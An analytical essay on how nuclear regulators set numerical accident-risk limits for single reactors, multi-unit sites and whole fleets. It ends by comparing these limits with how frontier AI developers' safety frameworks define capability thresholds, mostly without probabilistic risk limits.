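By 1986 the United States had about 100 operating reactors. Over 20 years they would run for 2,000 reactor-years. At the benchmark rate of 10⁻⁴ core damage accidents per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents was 2,000 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.2, and the chance of at least one was 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

*Complacency on Nuclear Safety*, an opinion article that the Los Angeles Times published a few weeks after Chernobyl, cited safety analyses of several US plants that implied a much higher figure, about a 45% chance of a core meltdown at one of the 100 reactors in the next 20 years. People usually attribute this estimate to testimony that the NRC gave Congress in 1985. Solving 1 − e^(−2,000 × rate) = 0.45 gives a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, so the 45% figure follows if the average reactor had three times the benchmark risk.

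The same calculation shows how much the earlier estimates and limits would have mattered in a fleet of 1,000:

| Source of the rate | Accidents per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in 20 years, 100 reactors | Chance of at least one in 20 years, 1,000 reactors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning Research's upper bound | 2 × 10⁻³ | 98% | Almost 100% |
| Rate implied by the 45% figure | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% | 99.8% |
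| NRC's core damage benchmark | 10⁻⁴ | 18% | 86% |
| *Reactor Safety Study* | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5% | 63% |
| WASH-1270 objective | 10⁻⁶ | 0.2% | 2% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Planning Research's rate is an estimate for major accidents, WASH-1270's is a limit on accidents that exceed the siting doses, and the other three are for core melts or core damage.

James Asselstine, a commissioner from 1982 to 1987, considered the existing level of safety unacceptable. He dissented in 1985 when the Commission declared existing plants safe enough in its policy on severe accidents. In May 1986 he told Congress that the country could expect a core meltdown within 20 years at the current level of safety. His warning was slightly stronger than the 45% estimate, which makes a meltdown a little less likely than not, but it fairly conveyed the size of the risk. He supported the safety goals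 that August, but wanted them to also limit how often a containment could fail after core damage.

The Los Angeles Times article makes a similar case against the NRC. The NRC had rejected changes that would have halved the risk of a severe accident at the two Indian Point reactors in New York, the US reactor site with the most people living nearby. It had also adopted a rule requiring anyone who proposed a safety improvement to an existing plant to prove that it was worthwhile. Halving the risk at all 100 reactors would have reduced the 45% chance to 26%.

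The 45% figure warrants caution. The analyses covered only some plants, and the NRC's staff had warned in 1978 that the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimates applied only to reactors similar to the two it examined. A few bad plants can also account for most of the total risk. If 90 reactors had a rate of 10⁻⁴ and ten had a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻³, the average would be 3 × 10⁻⁴, but those ten would account for 70% of the risk. The best response would then be to find and fix them, and the article did recommend that the NRC re-examine every plant.

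The estimates were also very uncertain. Rasmussen's team thought their probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five. If the 3 × 10⁻⁴ estimate has the same margin of error, the chance of a meltdown in 20 years could be anywhere from 11% to 95%. The calculation assumes a constant rate, but the rate can fall as owners fix known faults and rise as equipment ages.

More analysis did not always lower the estimates. In a later study of five plants, the NRC noted that experience had revealed new types of failure, including leaking seals in the pumps that circulate the reactor's cooling water, and new ways for operators to recover before the core was damaged. It advised caution about any core damage frequency below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year because the methods might still miss something. This makes it hard to show that a reactor meets a limit of 10⁻⁶, but it matters less for an estimate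 of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

No US reactor melted down in the following 20 years. If the 45% estimate was correct, there was a 55% chance of this happening, so it is almost no evidence against the estimate.

### Is there a goal for society as a whole?

The risk analyst Vicki Bier and her colleagues argue that the United States has no true societal-risk goal. The two health objectives support their view, because both limit the risk to an average person near one plant. The NRC does have a qualitative societal goal, but it has no separate number for checking whether the country's reactors meet it.

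The objectives therefore treat a plant near a city the same as a plant in a desert. In 1986, Bernthal asked whether it was reasonable to hold Zion, near Chicago, and Palo Verde, in Arizona, to the same standard for individual risk when they posed such different risks to the country.

The objectives also cover only deaths. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, although radiation killed few if any of them. An accident like this could satisfy both health objectives and still be a national disaster. The advisory committee recognised the problem in 1980, when it discussed the loss of farmland or an important aquifer, but it could not find a sound basis for a limit.

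A severe accident at one plant can also affect other plants. In 1978, the NRC's staff estimated that a failed shutdown with severe consequences might force other operating reactors to close. They valued avoiding this at $1.5 million to $23 million per plant, in addition to the direct benefits. This cost depends on how many similar reactors are running, which is not a factor in either health objective.

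There is still a good case for the existing goals. A person who lives beside a reactor has the same claim to protection whether the country has ten reactors or 1,000, and a limit on individual risk provides that protection. The goals also let the NRC assess one plant without knowing how many other plants utilities will build. Britain's HSE gave up its programme-wide limit in 1992 partly for this reason.

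The comparison with coal is the strongest argument against capping the total number of deaths from nuclear power. If 100 more reactors each just met the advisory committee's goal, they would cause about 175 expected cancer deaths a year. If they replaced coal plants, they would prevent roughly 900 to 17,500 deaths a year by the committee's estimates. A fixed national cap on nuclear deaths could prevent this switch from coal, which the NRC's qualitative goal would allow.

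Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, added that owners have a financial reason to prevent core damage, since it can destroy a very expensive plant. He thought protecting this investment could often be a stricter constraint than public safety. But he accepted that the NRC must set requirements for remote siting and containment buildings, which protect the public rather than the plant.

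A fleet-wide figure for core damage could still be useful, although these arguments justify individual limits and count against a rigid cap on deaths. The NRC could keep both health objectives and use a national core damage frequency as a benchmark for deciding when its rules need to be stricter, much as Bernthal proposed. If that benchmark were one accident per 100 years, a fleet of 100 reactors could average 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the same as the present benchmark. If the fleet grew to 300, the average would have to fall to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵.

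## Counting risk when there are more reactors

A national benchmark for core damage depends on what counts as one reactor. Utilities could add 300 gigawatts of nuclear power with 300 large reactors or with 4,000 small ones of 75 megawatts each. If every reactor had a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, the large fleet would have a core damage accident about once in 330 years and the small-reactor fleet about once in 25. But each accident at a small reactor would involve much less radioactive material.

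*Second Status Paper on the Staff's Proposed Regulatory Structure* (Reyes, 2005) explained that the NRC's staff had traditionally assessed the risk from each reactor separately, regardless of its size or how many others shared the site. This mattered little at the time, because no American site had more than three licensed reactors and many plants already met the safety goals.

Someone who lives beside a nuclear plant is at risk from every reactor there, so it makes most sense to measure individual risk for the whole site. A government comparing nuclear power with coal needs the harm per unit of electricity, a measure the NRC's advisory committee used in 1980. It also needs the total meltdown frequency across the country's reactors to know how often it will have to deal with one.

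In April 2004 the committee recommended that the health objectives apply to the site as a whole, according to the NRC. Its members disagreed about the core damage goal, and one view was that it "should depend on the total number of reactors nationwide". The staff replied that a few more large reactors on an existing site would add little risk, especially as new ones should be safer. This reply is reasonable for one site, but it doesn't address the national total.

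The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group, warned that unless the NRC changed its rules, new reactors would not be significantly safer and the chance of a catastrophe would rise with their number. It reasoned that safety features cost money, so a safer design can lose customers to a cheaper one. It also complained of weak enforcement, since more than three dozen reactors met neither the 1980 nor the 2004 fire rules.

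### Three cores and one tsunami

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the grid supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Without power for cooling, the cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted over the next few days.

If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year and the three were independent, the chance of core damage at all three in the same year would be one in a trillion. But if a tsunami that would damage all three cores came once in 10,000 years, the chance would be 1 in 10,000. An analyst could estimate each reactor's risk correctly, including the risk from that tsunami, and still not notice that all three cores would be damaged together.

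Adding the three estimates gives 3 × 10⁻⁴ damaged cores per year. This is the correct expected number, but it could be misread as a one-core accident every 3,300 years, when the site would have a three-core accident every 10,000 years.

The historical accident rate has the same ambiguity. The world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years by 2011. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were three accidents that damaged five cores. Counting cores gives a rate of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and counting accidents gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁴.

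Reactors on one site can also affect each other once an accident has begun. At Fukushima, an explosion at reactor 1 damaged cables that workers had laid to restore power to reactor 2, and hydrogen from reactor 3 leaked into the building of reactor 4 and exploded there. A surviving generator at reactor 6 also supplied reactor 5, which helped keep both cores from melting. An analyst who assumes the neighbouring reactors are running normally will miss both the damage they can cause and the benefits of sharing equipment.

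Adding up the risk from all the reactors on the site would not have been enough at Fukushima, because a calculation that underestimated the risk from large tsunamis would still have made the plant look safe. In *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan*, Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026) blame a "safety myth", the belief that a plant which complied with the rules was completely safe. Japan had been reluctant to include probabilistic risk assessment in its rules, and the plant's owner put off important tsunami defences in 2008.

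### How to add up the risk at a site

For a site-level assessment, analysts first list everything that could release radioactivity, including the pools that hold spent fuel. They then separate initiating events that affect one reactor, such as a burst pipe, from those that can affect several, such as an earthquake or a loss of grid power. For shared events, they model the reactors together, along with any equipment and staff the reactors share. Finally, they add up the frequencies of the outcomes and estimate the combined release when more than one core melts.

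Take a site with two identical reactors. Causes that affect only one reactor damage each core at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year. A severe flood comes once in 10,000 years and has a 10% chance of damaging any given core. The reactors have similar defences, so a flood that damages one core damages the other half the time. A flood therefore has a 5% chance of damaging both cores and a 15% chance of damaging at least one:

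each reactor = 4 × 10⁻⁵ + (10⁻⁴ × 10%) = 5 × 10⁻⁵

at least one core = 2 × (4 × 10⁻⁵) + (10⁻⁴ × 15%) = 9.5 × 10⁻⁵

both cores = 10⁻⁴ × 5% = 5 × 10⁻⁶

| Yearly result | If the reactors were independent | With the shared flood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected damaged cores | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Chance of damage to at least one core | 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Chance of damage to both cores | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

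The flood accounts for a fifth of each reactor's risk, but it makes a double accident 2,000 times more likely. If an accident at one reactor also had a 2% chance of spreading to the other, for example by forcing workers out of a shared control room, the chance of a double accident would rise to about 6.8 × 10⁻⁶.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance that the second core melts when the first one does. Such accidents are too rare for operating records to help much, so analysts have to judge the chance from details like whether both sets of pumps stand at the same height. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical organisations, and still lists combining risks from several reactors among the emerging challenges.

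### Twelve small modules

Small modular reactors make this problem more pressing, because developers plan to put many of them on one site. If twelve independent modules each have a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, the total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per plant-year. That is twelve times the figure for one large reactor built to the same standard, and slightly above the NRC's benchmark for a single reactor.

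Each module might hold a twelfth as much radioactive material as the large reactor. The plant would then have twelve times as many accidents, each a twelfth of the size, and the expected release would be the same.

The expected number of early deaths could be lower, because a small release might leave everyone below the minimum dose at which radiation kills people quickly. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare put that dose at 100 rem, with early death "quite likely" above 300 to 400 rem. Cancer deaths would probably fall only in proportion to the release. Some costs might hardly fall, since even a small meltdown could lead a government to shut every reactor of the same design.

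The modules also may not be independent. NRC's *Resolved Policy Issues* notes that in the NuScale design, one pool of water absorbs heat from all the modules and the spent fuel. Owners may want to install new modules while others are running, which means moving heavy loads near operating reactors. If a tenth of each module's risk came from events that damaged all twelve, the plant would have a twelve-core accident once in a million years, in addition to single-core accidents at 1.08 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The expected release would not change, but the worst accident would be as large as one at a big reactor.

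The NRC could judge each module alone, which would allow a twelve-module plant twelve times the core damage frequency of a large reactor. The advisory committee wanted to hold the combined health risk from all reactors on a site to the existing objectives. Reyes described a staff proposal that would combine the risk only from modules that together replace one large reactor.

Under that proposal, the NRC would ignore a module's size when assessing how well the plant prevents accidents. If twelve modules had to share the benchmark of 10⁻⁴, each module's share would be at most 8.3 × 10⁻⁶, so modules at 10⁻⁵ would narrowly fail. The NRC would give the plant credit for the smaller amount of radioactive material in each module only when assessing how well the plant limits the harm from releases.

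Reyes did not ask the commissioners to approve the proposal, and the NRC's later decisions stayed closer to its usual practice. According to the NRC, the Commission responded to a 2010 staff paper by reaffirming that its existing goals were "sufficient for new plants". In 2011 the staff preferred to license each module individually. Guidance that took effect in 2016 tells reviewers how to consider risks involving several modules, and the NRC now regards both issues as closed. Reviewers therefore look for accidents that could spread among modules, but the Commission did not adjust its numerical goals for the number of modules.

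### Stricter goals in other countries

Many countries set a stricter core damage figure for new reactors than for existing ones. The most common benchmark is 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, a tenth of the American figure. These examples come from the survey by Gordon and colleagues:

| Country | Existing reactors | New reactors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 10⁻⁴ (objective) | 10⁻⁵ (objective) |
| South Korea | 10⁻⁴ (objective) | 10⁻⁵ (objective) |
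| Hungary | 10⁻⁴ (limit) | 10⁻⁵ (limit) |
| Finland | 10⁻⁵ (objective) | 10⁻⁵ (limit) |
| Netherlands | 10⁻⁶ (limit) | 10⁻⁶ (limit) |
| United States | 10⁻⁴ (objective) | No separate figure |

Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. A tenfold tightening can offset a tenfold increase in the number of reactors, but only after the old ones have closed, and the tightening happens only once.

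Britain sets some of its targets for a whole site. The risk of death for a person off the site should be below 10⁻⁴ per year, with an objective of 10⁻⁶. Britain also has a societal target for accidents that kill 100 people, with an upper level of 10⁻⁵ per year for each site and an objective of 10⁻⁷. Regulators use these figures to inform decisions and generally do not spend resources seeking improvements once risk is below the objectives. Even then, the owner has a legal duty to reduce risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

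A site target becomes stricter for each reactor as the owner adds reactors to the site. The upper level for large accidents is 10⁻⁵ per year for the whole site, so two reactors can have a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ each, and twelve can have about 8 × 10⁻⁷ each. But an owner who builds at a new site can use the full 10⁻⁵ again. Ten sites at the upper level would have a combined frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, the same as HSE's abandoned limit for the whole British programme, although the two may define a large accident differently.

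South Korea also limits individual risk, but applies the limit to each reactor. The limit for early death is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, so people near six reactors that each just met it could face a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

The Netherlands goes further than Britain in penalising large accidents. An accident that kills *n* people, for *n* above 10, may happen at most 10⁻³ ÷ *n*² times per year, so the limit is 10⁻⁷ for 100 deaths and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000. The limit covers only deaths from high radiation doses, not later cancers, and does not depend on how many plants the country has.

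### Japan's caesium limit

Japan's nuclear regulator has an interim objective for releases of caesium-137, which can contaminate land for decades. A release of more than 100 terabecquerels should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. One terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. The Fukushima accident released roughly 100 times the threshold amount. The objective covers land contamination and long evacuations, which the American health objectives leave out.

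*Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants* (Kim and Kim, 2018) traces the amount to 0.1% of the caesium in a reactor with 1,800 megawatts of thermal power. Kim and Kim simulated a release of this size and found little immediate danger to health. In most places, the radiation dose from the ground over four days stayed below the level at which American guidance recommends shelter or evacuation. With a release ten times larger, the dose exceeded that level in several areas.

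This is good evidence about immediate harm, but four days is too short to show whether people could live on the land for years. Kim and Kim also repeat an argument that the fallout would be small if it spread over 100 square kilometres. Fallout spread over that area would amount to a million becquerels per square metre, about 27 times the level officials used to define contaminated land after Chernobyl.

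A fixed release limit does work sensibly for small reactors. A module with a thermal power of 250 megawatts would hold about 14,000 terabecquerels of caesium on the same assumptions, so it would have to release 0.7% of its caesium to reach the limit, compared with 0.1% for the 1,800-megawatt reactor. The limit is still inadequate for a site with several reactors if analysts assess each one alone. If a tsunami caused three reactors to release 50 terabecquerels each, the site would exceed the limit even though no single reactor did.

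Zheng and colleagues are more concerned about Japan's core damage goal. Japanese utilities already claim core damage frequencies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, so a goal of 10⁻⁴ would require no improvement and might encourage a new safety myth. But Zheng and colleagues also warn that a stricter goal could lead to a "curse of 10⁻⁶", in which utilities adjust their assumptions until their calculations meet it. Japan's regulator mostly comments on the utilities' calculations in general terms and does not rigorously verify them.

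They propose keeping an absolute limit on health risk and having each utility set a goal below its own current estimate. Utilities would revise these goals in safety reviews every ten years and commit to physical improvements. This would keep pressure on plants that already meet the national figure. However, a utility that starts with a pessimistic estimate would have an easier goal, because it could meet part of the goal by making the estimate more accurate.

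The utilities' figures already warrant caution. The utilities estimate the risk from particular external events, such as earthquakes and tsunamis, at only 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰ per reactor-year. Such events can damage several reactors together, as one did within 45 years of Japan's first commercial reactor starting up. Defences built since Fukushima should have lowered the risk a great deal, but nobody can check a figure like 10⁻¹⁰ against experience.

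### American growth plans and the new licensing rule

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The order sets a goal of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 gigawatts by 2050. To keep the national number of core damage accidents constant during that growth, the average rate per gigawatt would have to fall by a little over 40% each decade.

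A new licensing rule, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. The NRC (2026) wrote it in response to the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, to suit designs that do not use ordinary water cooling. The agency says that when it proposed the rule, it aimed for "an equivalent level of safety" to operating plants. Keeping each new reactor as safe as existing ones would not offset the risk added by having more reactors.

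Part 53 is voluntary, and developers can still use the older licensing rules. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that applicants who choose Part 53 propose their own risk measures and objectives. They must also make more use of probabilistic risk assessment, which the NRC expects to cover effects among modules. The eCFR text requires the objectives to be acceptable to the NRC and to provide an appropriate level of safety, but that criterion contains no number. The NRC's 2026 draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, describes approaches that the staff would accept.

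The final rule also dropped a proposed requirement to keep the public's exposure to routine radioactive discharges as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC said its general radiation standards were sufficient.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page rule that combines 17 reforms to reactor licensing, and its chairman expected the commissioners to review the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The rule would amend the NRC's regulations but would not by itself change the 1986 safety goals, which are a separate policy statement.

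In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets developers use data from government demonstration reactors in commercial applications. Developers must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, as ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reported. The data could improve risk estimates for new designs, though a few demonstration reactors cannot confirm very low accident rates.

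The NRC has also moved to narrow the role of the advisory committee that raised the idea of a goal based on the number of reactors in the country. A rule published in November 2026 would remove the committee's power to recommend new regulations and receive a reply within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections. The commissioners could still ask the committee to study such a goal.

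### Does any rule tighten as the fleet grows?

In the international survey, no limit or objective for core damage, releases or public risk depends on how many reactors a country has. Britain's site targets come closest, but they account only for reactors added at the same site.

Some countries tighten their requirements over time. French regulators review each plant every ten years and compare it with modern designs, and they can order improvements as a condition of continued operation. The requirements tighten because technology advances, so they would tighten even if the number of reactors never changed.

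Adding reactors has little effect on the American test for requiring improvements at existing plants. The NRC must require whatever is necessary for adequate protection, regardless of cost. For anything beyond that, it generally has to show that the improvement is substantial and worth its cost. With four times as many reactors, the total benefit of an improvement is about four times as large, but so is the cost of installing it. Only costs that owners can share, such as engineering work, become easier to justify.

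### Whether safer designs would offset a fourfold fleet

The *Reactor Safety Study* estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year is a rough figure for older American plants. New designs have much lower claimed rates. Westinghouse, for example, puts its AP1000, a large reactor already operating in Georgia, at about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 100 times lower. If each large reactor supplies one gigawatt, the possible fleets compare as follows:

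| Fleet | Expected core damage accidents per year | Average interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 older reactors | 0.005 | 200 years |
| 100 older reactors and 300 more that are no safer | 0.02 | 50 years |
| 100 older reactors and 300 new ones at 10⁻⁵ | 0.008 | 125 years |
| 100 older reactors and 300 new ones at 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00515 | 194 years |
| 400 new reactors at 10⁻⁵, with the older ones closed | 0.004 | 250 years |
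| 100 older reactors and 4,000 independent 75-megawatt modules at 10⁻⁵ | 0.045 | 22 years |

If the AP1000 figure is right, 300 of them would raise the national risk by only 3%. At the common international benchmark of 10⁻⁵, they would raise it by 60%, unless owners also improved the older plants from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The Japanese utilities' estimates, if accurate, suggest that such an improvement is possible.

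The claimed figure deserves less confidence than the benchmark. It is a calculated figure far below 10⁻⁵, and the NRC has advised caution with figures under that level. If the AP1000's true rate were 10⁻⁵, 20 times the claimed rate, the increase would be 60% instead of 3%. Hundreds of reactors built to one design would also share any mistake in it, as the 737 MAX fleet did.

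## The risk limits AI developers and regulators now use

Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits on how often a catastrophe may happen, but the companies that build the most capable AI models have mostly avoided doing so. Their safety frameworks, which they write and publish themselves, list dangerous capabilities a model might develop and the safeguards the company should have in place by then. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, but they could define those thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of by an estimate of risk.

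### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers required safeguards. For example, a company might test whether a new model can help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and restrict access if it can. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

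They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply. A company can test what its model can do, but to estimate the risk it also has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards would fail and how much damage would follow. A numerical limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and choosing the number means deciding how much harm the benefits of AI are worth. But a company that has written its limit down in advance will find it harder to talk itself into accepting more risk when a product is ready.

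Koessler and colleagues suggested in 2024 that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable. Its analysts then build a risk model of the steps from an AI system's abilities to actual harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. British officials derived the one-in-a-billion figure for airliners in a similar way, starting from an accident rate and working down to something engineers could check. AI developers have generally published capability thresholds without stating how much risk they consider acceptable.

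The result of testing a model against a capability threshold usually does not depend on exposure. It is the same whether the company runs 1,000 instances or a million.

Capability tests are also becoming less clear-cut. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

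### What three developers limit

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. A model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need to recruit. These weapons could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic says, its developer should make a strong argument that the model will not make an attack with such weapons "significantly more likely".

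Anthropic does not attach a probability to that phrase, which could apply to each user or to all users together. If each of 100 million users' annual chance of causing a catastrophe rose by one in a billion, no single user would be significantly more dangerous, but the expected number of catastrophes would rise by 0.1 a year.

The sabotage threshold does depend partly on use. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a model could cross it because a company gave it more work. But Anthropic does not say how much reliance or access is too much.

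Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026, reasoning that the risk to society depends on what every developer does, and that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

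This argument is about fleet-wide risk, but it did not lead to a fleet-wide target. When Britain's HSE considered the risk from a whole programme of reactors, it named a total that could be divided among them. Anthropic has not named a total for the industry or a share for itself. It has promised to follow some of the recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

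The new policy also requires Risk Reports, which Anthropic says "quantify risk across all our deployed models". They therefore cover the company as a whole, unlike its earlier sabotage report, which covered only Claude Opus 4.6. In them, Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, so a higher risk can be acceptable if the expected benefits are also higher.

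*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind states its risk limit as a probability. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm".

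| Framework | Event it is meant to prevent | Probability stated? | What the limit applies to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Catastrophic harm by users, by people who steal a model or by an AI system itself | No | Increase in risk due to a developer's models; Risk Reports cover all deployed models |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No | Each model's capabilities, with some allowance for what competitors do |
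| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Severe harm", undefined | No | Each model's capabilities; no explicit acceptance criteria for misaligned AI |

OpenAI and Anthropic use numbers to define some of the AI capabilities that would concern them. One of OpenAI's thresholds is an AI system that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research met if, among other things, AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. Neither threshold specifies how much risk the company would accept once it is met.

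### Limits on added risk

Several frameworks limit the risk a company adds to what would exist anyway. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could relax its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI has a similar clause. Meta's framework concerns models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

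There is a reasonable case for Meta's test. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one denies people its benefits and may prevent very little harm. But once two companies offer models with the same dangerous capability, neither model uniquely enables the harm, so both companies could pass the test while the public faced the full risk.

A baseline that moves with the industry causes a similar problem over time. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and ten developers release models one after another, each raising the existing chance by a tenth. Each developer can truthfully say that it added little, but after the tenth release the chance is 2.6%.

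The US safety goals for reactors also limit added risk, but they avoid this problem. The NRC caps the risk from a nuclear plant at 0.1% of the risk its neighbours already face from other causes, so a utility cannot justify a more dangerous reactor by pointing to a competitor's. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is closer to this approach, because Anthropic suggests comparing a model with a world in which people have only the best AI of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents the drift, but Anthropic would still need to say how large an increase is significant.

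### A top score of 10%

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One criterion was whether the company expressed its risk tolerance, the most risk it would accept, as a combination of probability and severity. No company scored above 10%, the score for a bare acknowledgement. OpenAI got 10% for defining severe harm, although it gave no acceptable probability. Meta got the same score for saying it hoped its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

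The companies did better at describing what they wanted to avoid. xAI set a severity threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Meta scored 75% on this criterion for listing catastrophic outcomes such as widespread fraud. But these descriptions are incomplete as risk limits because they don't include a probability. The FAA both defines a catastrophic failure condition and limits its probability to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

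The twelve companies also set no measurable limits for their safeguards. Such a limit could be, for instance, a promise that attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help will succeed less than 1% of the time. Almost none of the companies had sought outside advice on how much risk to accept.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores warrant some caution because SaferAI both proposed the criteria and carried out the assessment, and it had helped G42, one of the companies assessed, write its framework. The assessment covered only the written frameworks, so it could have missed better practices inside the companies, and it scored Anthropic's 2025 policy, not the 2026 rewrite. These limitations don't weaken the finding about probability much, because it depends less on judgement than the overall scores do.

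### Proposals for a number

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI proposes expressing a risk tolerance as a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to measure, the tolerance would be the probability of a named harm. One example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that someone damages critical infrastructure with the help of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

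A company would then turn the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. One is for what the AI model can do, such as succeed at a certain hacking task, and the other is for the safeguards that must be in place once the model can do it. The company would use a risk model to work out how good the safeguards must be, given the tolerance and the first threshold. To build the risk model, experts might estimate which task an AI would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by 10 percentage points.

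The 10% annual figure is only an illustration, and a fairly permissive one. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack that damages infrastructure in ten years is 65%. By comparison, a fleet of 100 reactors at the NRC's benchmark has about a 1% chance of core damage per year, although damage to infrastructure could be much less serious than a meltdown.

Campos and colleagues describe a risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, so the 10% should presumably cover all developers' models together. If five companies each applied it to their own models instead, and their risks were independent, the combined yearly chance would be up to 41%.

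They compare their approach with the FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight hour, which they convert to one catastrophic accident in 114,155 years of flying. But that limit applies to each failure condition, so an airplane with 100 conditions at the limit would have a catastrophe about once in 1,140 years of continuous flight. Anyone who copies the aviation limit for AI would therefore have to decide how many ways of failing it covers.

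*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of human-level AI. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board that would set acceptable levels of risk, possibly with a lower tolerance for an irreversible loss of control than for other harms. With a single project, the board would not have to divide a national allowance among competitors. As a precedent, she cites the NRC's figure of one core meltdown in 10,000 years. She treats this as a limit that reactor designers must prove they meet, but the NRC uses it as a benchmark, not a licence condition.

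*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review of the field, sets out unresolved questions at each stage of managing risk. It deliberately leaves the solutions to others and does not propose a numerical risk limit. It notes that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and assume a system with a narrow purpose. An analyst normally starts by defining what a system is for, who will use it and in what conditions. With a general-purpose model, the dangers also depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what software they build around it. Most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically, so they lack the starting point for a calculation like the FAA's.

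### One use or a whole year of use

The European Union's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. This definition could be a basis for a numerical limit, but the Act does not specify what the probability refers to. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that this choice can change how risky a system appears.

They compare it to a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains on 40% of such days, or that each minute has a 40% chance of rain. On the second reading, it will almost certainly rain at some point in the day. Likewise, an AI system can have a tiny probability of causing harm in any one interaction but a high probability of causing harm at least once during the year.

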